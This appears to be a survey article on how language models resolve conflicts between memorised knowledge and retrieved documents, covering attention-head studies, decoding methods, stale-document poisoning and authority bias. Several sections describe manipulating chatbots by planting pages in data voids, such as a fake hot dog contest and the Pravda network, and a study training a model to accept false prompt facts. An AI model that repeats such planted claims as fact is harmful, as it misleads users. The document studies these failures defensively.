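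$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the list for token i after layer ℓ. The attention heads add $a_i^{\ell}$, and the feed-forward block adds $m_i^{\ell}$. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An attention head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, then copies a weighted mix of the information stored there to the current position. When a model answers "What is the capital of France?" from memory, early feed-forward blocks add information associated with France at the word "France". In later layers, attention heads carry "Paris" from there to the final position, although the text never mentions Paris.

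Copying from a document works differently. Suppose a document says "The capital of France is Rome" and the model then has to continue "The capital of France is". A head in an early layer has recorded at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Rome" holds a record of "is". At the final "is", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, gives most of its weight to the position with that record and copies "Rome". According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), another survey, induction heads appear at the point in training when models suddenly get better at using their context.

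### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) made recall conflict with copying by giving GPT-2 XL a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asking for the capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model could recall, and blocked the flow of information between positions a few layers at a time.

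Information about the question reached the final position first, and the answer followed in the middle and late layers. When the model answered "Paris", blocking access to "Rome" made that answer more likely, while blocking access to "France" in the false statement made it less likely. The false statement therefore contributed to both answers, because it contained "Rome", which the model could copy, and "France", which helped it recall "Paris".

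Jin and colleagues ranked GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much each contributed to the remembered answer and to the document's answer. They called the top 5% in the first ranking "memory heads" and the top 5% in the second "context heads". According to them, a conflict arises when the two groups move different answers to the final position.

When they also placed a true statement beside the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it mostly copied "Paris" from the true statement instead of recalling it. This may help explain why the models Xie and colleagues tested kept their answers much more often when one passage supported those answers, although those models were far larger.

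If separate heads serve memory and context, switching off one group should make a model rely more on the other. On average across eight models, switching off context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Written instructions were much less reliable. When the researchers told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, its use of memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%, which is less surprising because the model had no post-training in following instructions.

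Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the task was simple and that the heads may have other functions. They did not measure what else the models lost when these heads stopped working.

### Heads that serve both

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can depend on the text. They tested Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with single false sentences and with coherent paragraphs that supported the same falsehoods. The table shows how the probability of the document's answer changed when they switched off each of the four strongest memory heads.

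| Head | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Switching off a memory head should make the document's answer more likely. When the document was a coherent paragraph, switching off two of the four heads made that answer less likely, so these heads had been contributing to the document's answer. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry information from memory and context at once, which they call superposition.

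The effects of changing several heads can also partly cancel out. With coherent paragraphs, Gemma gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. But switching off the top ten raised it to just 0.14, even though each of the ten changes helped on its own. A later head works on what earlier layers have added, so changing an early head can change what a later one does.

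Li and colleagues show how this could happen in a two-layer network with one head per layer. In training, the network learns to recall facts and to copy the word that followed an earlier cue, but never has to do both at once. They prove that the second head can handle both tasks, and that training can produce such a head under simplified assumptions. When a prompt contains both a known subject and a word to copy, the answer depends on which association is stronger in the weights. Copying also relies on information from the first head, so if a researcher switches that head off, the second stops copying and recalls the fact instead. Treating both as "context heads" and switching them off therefore removes the recall that the researcher wanted to strengthen.

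Their method, Just Run Twice (JUICE), tries to avoid this problem. It uses four examples to select about five heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, in every type of conflict. It then runs the model once without changes and records what those heads produce. In a second run, it adds or subtracts scaled copies of those outputs, so the adjustments do not depend on heads that earlier adjustments have disturbed. These are Gemma's average scores for giving the true answer on six kinds of fact.

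| Method | No false text | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Switching off context heads | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JUICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Switching off context heads lowered Gemma's score by 17 points on questions with no false text, which supports the worry that those heads have other uses. JUICE avoided that loss, and it can also make a model rely more on its context. In both cases, someone has to choose whether the model should favour its memory or its context. These were small base models answering short factual questions, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

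Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They converted each layer's output into token probabilities as if it were the last layer, and found that the remembered answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with the late stage Jin and colleagues identified. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the pattern varied between model families.

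The balance also changed greatly with details that have nothing to do with which answer is right. Rewording the question alone shifted one model's use of memory by 95 percentage points. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, such filler lowered that share by as much as 39 points. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore argue that a model has no stable, general preference for memory or context. Their results also suggest caution about any list of memory heads based on one style of question.

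Jeripity Venkata cites evidence that a model can fail to follow a document because the attention heads that copy from it lose track of the text, or because feed-forward blocks overwrite what those heads have copied.

### Adjusting the probabilities as the model writes

Other methods leave the heads alone and adjust the model's output. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. For every token, the software calculates one set of probabilities with the document in the context and another without it. It then favours the tokens that the document made more likely:

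$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{doc}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here y is a possible next token, $p_{\text{doc}}$ is its probability with the document, and $p_{\text{mem}}$ is its probability without it. The strength, α, controls the size of the adjustment, and the software rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Take the finance minister again. From memory alone, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. After it reads a news report that names B, A falls to 0.6 and B rises to 0.4, so A is still the likelier answer. With a strength of 1, the scores are

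$$B: 0.4 \times \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 1.6 \qquad A: 0.6 \times \frac{0.6}{0.9} = 0.4$$

The scores add up to 2, so B's new probability is 1.6/2, or 0.8. The report had multiplied the odds of B against A by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. A strength of 1 multiplies them by six again, to 4:1.

| Strength | Odds of B against A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | about 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
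| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 24 to 1 | 96% |

In one example from Shi and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still said the country had won it twice. For knowledge conflicts, they set the strength of context-aware decoding to 1. On Longpre's passages with swapped names, the method raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7%. The swapped name counts as the right answer in that test, so the model scored higher by repeating more falsehoods. Its score on unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

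CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, can push the balance either way. It first checks whether the document has made the model less certain, using entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

In the minister's case, entropy is 0.47 bits from memory and 0.97 bits with the report. Because entropy has risen, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict. It then scores the leading candidates by combining what memory favours with what the document has added:

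$$s(y) = \beta \log p_{\text{mem}}(y) + (1-\beta)\log\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}$$

A developer can choose β, the weight on memory, or let the software set it as

$$\beta = \frac{H_{\text{doc}}}{H_{\text{mem}} + H_{\text{doc}}}$$

The table applies the formula to the minister's case and gives Llama 3 8B's results on passages with false answers. Memory use in the table is the share of answers that matched the model's memory, counting only answers that matched either its memory or the passage.

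| Weight on memory (β) | Probability of B | Memory use, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 42.1% |
| 0.67 (set automatically for this example) | 29% | — |
| 1 | 10% | 71.9% |

*Parameters vs. Context* reports 43.5% memory use without CK-PLUG in its results, but its abstract gives the baseline as 42.1%. The two figures are close because a weight of 0.5 cancels the memory terms in the formula. Only half the logarithm of the document-based probability remains, so the tokens keep their usual order.

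Even at CK-PLUG's highest setting, many answers followed the passage. One reason may be that CK-PLUG acts only when a document makes the model less certain. If the news report had raised B's probability to 95%, entropy would have fallen to 0.29 bits and CK-PLUG would have changed nothing, even though the report had reversed the model's answer. CK-PLUG could miss a very persuasive false document for the same reason. But skipping the check is worse. With the weight at 0, Llama 3 8B's output contained either the remembered answer or the passage's answer 82.4% of the time with the check and only 53.8% without it.

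### Which store deserves the trust?

Nothing in these formulas identifies the right answer. If the news report had confused B with the cousin, C, and the model had given C the same 40%, context-aware decoding would also have raised C to 80%. The document's date and source affect the result only through the model's probabilities. The network may contain more direct signals, such as signals of the year or a source's authority, but these methods don't use them.

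Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that context-aware decoding and three of its successors are versions of one formula:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{1-\tau}\,p_{\text{doc}}(y)^{\tau}$$

If τ is between 0 and 1, the result lies between the model's memory and its ordinary answer with the document; above 1, it moves past that answer, further from memory. A strength of 1 in context-aware decoding equals a τ of 2. All four methods mostly use τ values above 1, which helps when the document corrects a mistake but magnifies the error when the document is wrong. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) presents a newer method that adjusts its strength to the severity of the conflict but is still designed to make the model follow its context.

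Jiang and colleagues instead decide for each token whether to favour the document or memory. If the highest token probability with the document is greater than the highest from memory, their method amplifies the document's influence. Otherwise it moves back towards memory. When memory was right and the document wrong, the share of exactly correct answers rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four model families, though most answers in these cases were still wrong or inexact. The share did not fall when the document was right.

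Confidence is also misleading in the minister's case. The model's highest probability is 0.9 from memory and 0.6 with the report, so the method used by Jiang and colleagues would shift the model towards A. CK-PLUG's automatic setting does the same, lowering B from 40% to 29%. If CK-PLUG acts whenever entropy rises, its automatic weight on memory is above 0.5 every time it acts, so it can only push towards memory. Bi and colleagues found that this setting improved accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons on tasks that used Wikipedia passages, by up to 6.4 points. Such an improvement is plausible when a search returns irrelevant passages and the facts are old. But a model is often most confident about a long-serving minister just after that minister has left office. These methods are therefore most useful when a developer already knows whether memory or the document is more reliable.

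### Training models to take up supplied facts

Training can change how a model uses facts in its context, including facts it was not trained on. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on documents about invented facts, each preceded by the relevant fact, so that it would accept new facts in safety tests. They then gave it facts that had not appeared in training and counted the answers that relied on them without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

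The starting figure is low partly because the original model usually said where a supplied fact came from, which is good behaviour for a search assistant. The trained model was also more likely to credit the prompt when a fact was about events after its training cutoff, and it often gave up a supplied fact when users challenged it. Before training, words such as "false" appeared in the model's internal activity when it used a false fact from the prompt, but they largely disappeared after training. This readout is indirect, but it suggests that the same training could make a search assistant worse at noticing when a page is false.

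Developers more often train models to keep their answers within the supplied documents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a judge checks whether the context supports every claim in an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the question for the judge is whether the context supports the answer "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Training with this question made a small model better at following documents that contradict common knowledge, even though none of the test documents were in the training set.

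Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its reasoning less faithful to the context. In *GRACE* (2026), this lowered a small model's score for faithful reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both its reasoning and its answers.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains enough information to answer it and another that does not. The training rewards the model for answering from the first context and for declining to answer when given the second. This could reduce guessing when a search finds nothing useful, but it doesn't teach a model to reject a document that clearly states a wrong answer.

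## When does searching the web make an answer worse?

Searching makes an answer worse when the model would have been right from memory but the pages it finds are wrong. By the earlier calculation, a model that knows 70% of the answers needs documents that are right more than about 64% of the time for searching to help. Searches on well-covered subjects probably exceed that easily. The problems come from outdated pages, false pages on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about, and the first reports of breaking news.

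### Pages that used to be right

Official advice changes, but old pages often stay online. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of this kind from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They first asked each model the questions without any document and excluded those it got wrong. Then they added one outdated document per question and measured the share of answers that were no longer right. They call this rate "poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the documents.

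When the prompt only presented an old medical recommendation with its year, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its right answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training memory, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. The table gives the losses under that instruction in all four fields, on slightly different sets of questions.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
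|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Neither larger models nor models that knew more were consistently better at resisting outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, probably under the same instruction. In law, 12 of its 46 correct answers were overturned.

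The 30% and 37% figures are a better guide to what an ordinary search might do, although the test was simple. Each document was a single sentence with a year and a recommendation, and the test included no competing pages. The higher figures are relevant to search assistants whose developers want them to stick to the documents.

Searching less would not solve the problem, because current documents help models answer correctly, especially about recent changes. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical documents instead, four of six open models answered all 87 questions correctly, and the other two missed one each. Without documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered every question about long-settled medical reversals correctly, but only 76% and 87%, respectively, of those about recent ones. The recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

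### Why a date is not enough

An obvious remedy is to show the model when a page appeared. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 cases where advice was reversed and official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with the current date set before the change and once with it set after. A perfect model would always give the old answer in the first case and never in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

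| Model | Dates only | Expiry date stated in a sentence | Expiry date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

The poor results in the first column are partly because a page's date alone doesn't show whether its information is still correct. A page from 2015 about the boiling point of water is still right, but one about a tax rate probably isn't. To know that the rate has changed, a model has to remember the change or find a page that reports it. When the prompt stated an expiry date, the models only had to compare two dates, and the larger ones did that almost perfectly. The attention heads that contributed to these decisions also contributed to ordinary date comparisons and to numerical thresholds, which suggests that the models were using a general skill. They lacked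 the expiry date, which most web pages don't give.

General suspicion of old pages doesn't help much either. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way. When they used a separate prompt to tell it to follow the outdated documents, it gave the superseded answer to 32 of 53 questions it had answered correctly without them.

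Software can also filter the pages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked pages by the score

$$s = 0.5 \times \text{relevance} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times \text{replacement}$$

Relevance measures how close the page's meaning is to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the page contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another. Suppose a collection runs from 2010 to 2026, and neither of two competing pages has such wording.

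| Page | Relevance | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current advice, dated 2024 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Old advice, dated 2016 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| The same old advice, redated 2026 after a website redesign | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Ranking by relevance alone would put the old advice first. The score corrects this because it also includes the date, but the redesigned page has the wrong date, so the old advice still comes first.

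In the experiment, the ranking also depended on correct dates. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. With correct dates, the ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but outdated documents still overturned more than half of the right answers in all four comparisons. Without dates, most of the gain disappeared, and with incorrect dates, the ranking never chose the current document. A stricter recency rule removed poisoning completely in an idealised test, but only because every current document had the right date.

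### One page on an empty subject

Researchers call a subject on which there is little reliable information a data void. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed how easily one person can fill one. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a search specialist told him that companies were manipulating chatbots with their own blog posts. He then published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first.

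Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking in Germain's article as fact. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that he spent about 20 minutes on the article and that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. His subject was a good choice because hardly anyone searches for it, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes.

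Germain also invented a group of traffic police who were famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his hot dog title with her own article, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that other blog posts helped, as did his BBC report, which repeated the claim in order to expose it. If he is right, a debunking can make a false claim look better supported when software doesn't distinguish between repeating a claim and endorsing it.

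These anecdotes about a joke don't establish how often such tricks work, but they show why a made-up contest is hard to detect. Nobody publishes a page to deny a contest that nobody has heard of, so a search for contrary evidence finds nothing. A real small contest might also appear online only in a post by the winner. A model with just that page can't tell whether the contest was real, but it can report that the only source is a man who ranked himself first.

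Germain found the same technique in use for health products and financial advice. He also described a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product in a category cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found in tests that one page under an attacker's control can be enough to change a model's answer in a range of settings.

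### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known accusation of planting pages on a large scale is against the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages and have hardly any human readers. The network is unrelated to the Russian newspaper Pravda. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

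In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, and said the network deliberately infiltrates the material that chatbots retrieve. According to Tweakers' Dutch news report *'Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws'*, 34% of the 450 answers about 15 claims repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no information.

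Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, got a very different result the following month. Of 416 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, only 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four used it to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third presented the Pravda page as one side of conflicting reports.

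Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for choosing obscure ones meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards. They also say it counted answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. This last criticism is hard to judge from outside, because NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunking.

Obscure questions can't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, and another five were about equally narrow claims. Those ten questions produced 320 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were among them, the rate would be under 7%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the wording, the standards for judging answers, or the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested.

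The two sides also disagree about why the chatbots cited Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, and their evidence is fairly good. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 from answers to their own narrow questions, which matched stories found only on Pravda sites. If the network had corrupted the chatbots more generally, its pages should also have appeared in answers about widely debunked claims.

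But a gap in coverage explains only why a search returns a Pravda page, not why the page was published. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and so doesn't seem to be aiming at gaps. Even without aiming, a network that publishes millions of articles will cover some subjects that nobody else does. NewsGuard's co-chief executive has himself blamed gaps in coverage (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*), and Lawfare attributes some failures to gaps and others to deliberate seeding. Neither audit settles whether the network has also affected what models learn in training, because a chatbot that searches could have picked up a claim from either training or search.

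The best remedy depends partly on why chatbots cite the Pravda network. Good reporting on neglected subjects would fill gaps in the search results. Blocking the network's sites would stop only the pages that a company recognises. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

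More recent results are better. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

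Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, too late to be of much use.

### The first hours of a news story

Breaking news briefly creates a data void, even on subjects that will soon be well covered. NewsGuard (2025) gave this as one reason chatbots did poorly in June 2025, when false claims about fast-moving events often spread before reliable reports appeared.

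Full Fact's daily questions showed chatbots changing their answers from one day to the next. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to fact-check and asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each. Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

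Readers can't work out an error rate from the 39 badly wrong answers without knowing how many answers the chatbots gave. The rate would be about one in five if they gave 200 answers, and about one in fifty if they gave 2,000. Any rate would apply only to claims that fact-checkers had thought worth checking, which are likely to be harder than most.

Many of the errors also involved pictures and videos, so they may reflect poor image recognition more than poor searching. Search failed more clearly when Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly found no such reports, but then linked to fake news articles as evidence that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

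Full Fact asked the models again after publishing each fact check. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or had misread a Green Party campaign video now answered correctly. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact checks to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still gave wrong information. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

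The trial therefore shows that search can make an answer worse or better depending on when someone asks. Chatbots can correct themselves once a reliable page exists, but people are likely to ask about a dramatic picture before then. Google said that the trial had used old models through a developer channel, and that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them on its website. By then the fact checks were probably online, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have answered in the first hours. OpenAI also objected that the trial didn't use the ordinary ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

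### Replacing one error with another

A model that relies too heavily on its training memory will deny real events. If its developer trained it to rely on every new page instead, it would accept Germain's contest and the Ryanair picture. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) describes a similar trade-off as chatbots adopted live search. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two rows.

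| Answers to questions about false news claims | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard emphasises the first row, but the chatbots also debunked more claims than before. Where they had previously declined to answer, they now gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose from 26% to 35%. Even this smaller rise is uncertain, because NewsGuard's monthly results vary widely. For example, the share of responses that repeated a false claim or gave no answer fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Companies also changed their models during the year, so search may not be the only cause.

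Better information about pages would reduce both kinds of error. Publishers of laws, medical guidance and software manuals could mark what each page replaces and when it stops applying, since the larger models used expiry dates well when they had them. Search tools could show the model when a page first appeared and when it was last edited. For news, a model could look for at least two independent reports before stating a claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass warnings about poorly covered subjects on to chatbots. The choice of pages also matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that built-in web search improved fact-checking, but inconsistently.

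A model that ignored every claim with a single source would leave out the hot dog contest, but also a village newspaper's report of a new mayor. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* recommends flagging thinly supported claims without dismissing legitimate views that appear on few pages. The model could do this by naming its one source in the first sentence and adding that it found no confirmation, which Meta AI left until its sixth paragraph.

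## Do models believe a source because it sounds authoritative?

An experimenter can test this by changing only the source credited with a claim. Suppose a model correctly answers that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus. The experimenter asks again, adding a note that the answer is Saturn. One version credits the note to "one source" and the other to "the verified source". Neither version gives any evidence about Ophelia. If the model switches to Saturn only in the second version, the authority cue caused the switch.

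### References, tone and relevance

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), found that signs of scholarship had little effect on models' answers. The researchers collected real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, in both orders, and asked for a one-word answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these comparisons, counting each order separately, in which the model's answer agreed with it.

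The researchers then edited the passages and compared the effect with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the text more confident had little effect or lowered the win rate. An opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. When the models rated how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5, their ratings barely matched the win rates.

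These models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. Wan and colleagues also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often couldn't tell who had published a passage. The study shows that adding references to a page did little to persuade these models, but not whether a well-known publisher's name would have persuaded them.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) later found that models are also influenced by the order of documents, which has nothing to do with evidence. Models nearly always noticed when the documents they were given disagreed, and usually identified which side each document took. But they were significantly less likely to give up their original answer when the documents supporting it came first.

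### Which institutions do models prefer?

When models are told where a claim comes from, they mostly favor the same sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting claims and attributed each to a government, a newspaper, a social media user or another individual. It presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first claim would show no preference for any source.

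The models' combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether or not those individuals were social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. Within each type of source, the models preferred the more popular sources.

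This order is sensible for many questions. A government is the best source for its own tax rates, and newspapers have editors who can catch mistakes. But a model that always followed this order would sometimes be misled. A government is a party to the dispute when the question is how many civilians its army has killed, and a local resident may know about a closed road before any newspaper does. Popularity is also only loosely related to accuracy.

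### A note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) of the research group Lossfunk measured how often an authority cue made a model abandon a correct answer. They asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a note that a verified source endorsed the wrong answer. The last column of the table counts only questions the model had answered correctly without the note.

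| Model | Wrong answers without the note | Right answers overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion (Google) | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion (Alibaba) | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.1% | 0.6% |

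Some of the overturned answers were probably lucky guesses. OLMo 3.1 did no better than chance without the note, so it may have had little knowledge to abandon. But guessing can't explain the results for the stronger models. GPT-5.4 got roughly 8% of the questions wrong without the note. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have guessed right on about another 8%. Those lucky guesses would make up only about 9% of its right answers, far less than the 44.7% that the note overturned.

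Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the note in only 0.6% of the answers that Kumar and Chopra's software could interpret. The software couldn't interpret almost a quarter of Gemini's answers. Kumar and Chopra still regard the low rate as a real difference between models, because the same prompt worked on the other seven, but they can't look inside a closed model to explain it.

The note's wording also mattered. In all five open models, the note saying "one source suggests the answer might be" followed by a wrong answer had the least effect, and the verified-source note had the most. But these notes differ in confidence as well as source, since "might be" is less confident. Gemma 4's results are better evidence that the source label has its own effect. It gave the wrong answer about 21% of the time when the note asserted it firmly without naming a source, and about 66% of the time when the note made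 even a weak mention of a verified source.

The placement of the endorsement also affected the results. Qwen3.5 gave the endorsed wrong answer 85% of the time when the endorsement was in a short note next to the question, but 41% of the time when the same endorsement was in a block of retrieved text. The rates for three other open models fell from between 83% and 98% to between about 57% and 70%. Models receive web search results as retrieved text, so the headline figures probably overstate the effect of a "verified" label on a search result. The models also had to answer in one short sentence, which left little room to point out that the note seemed wrong.

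### Are deference to sources and to users the same?

Developers train assistants to avoid sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra tested whether this training also protects models from a misleading source. In one version of each question, a verified source endorsed the wrong answer. In the other, the user claimed to be an expert in the field and to be "pretty sure" of that answer. The table gives the change in wrong answers, in percentage points.

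| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

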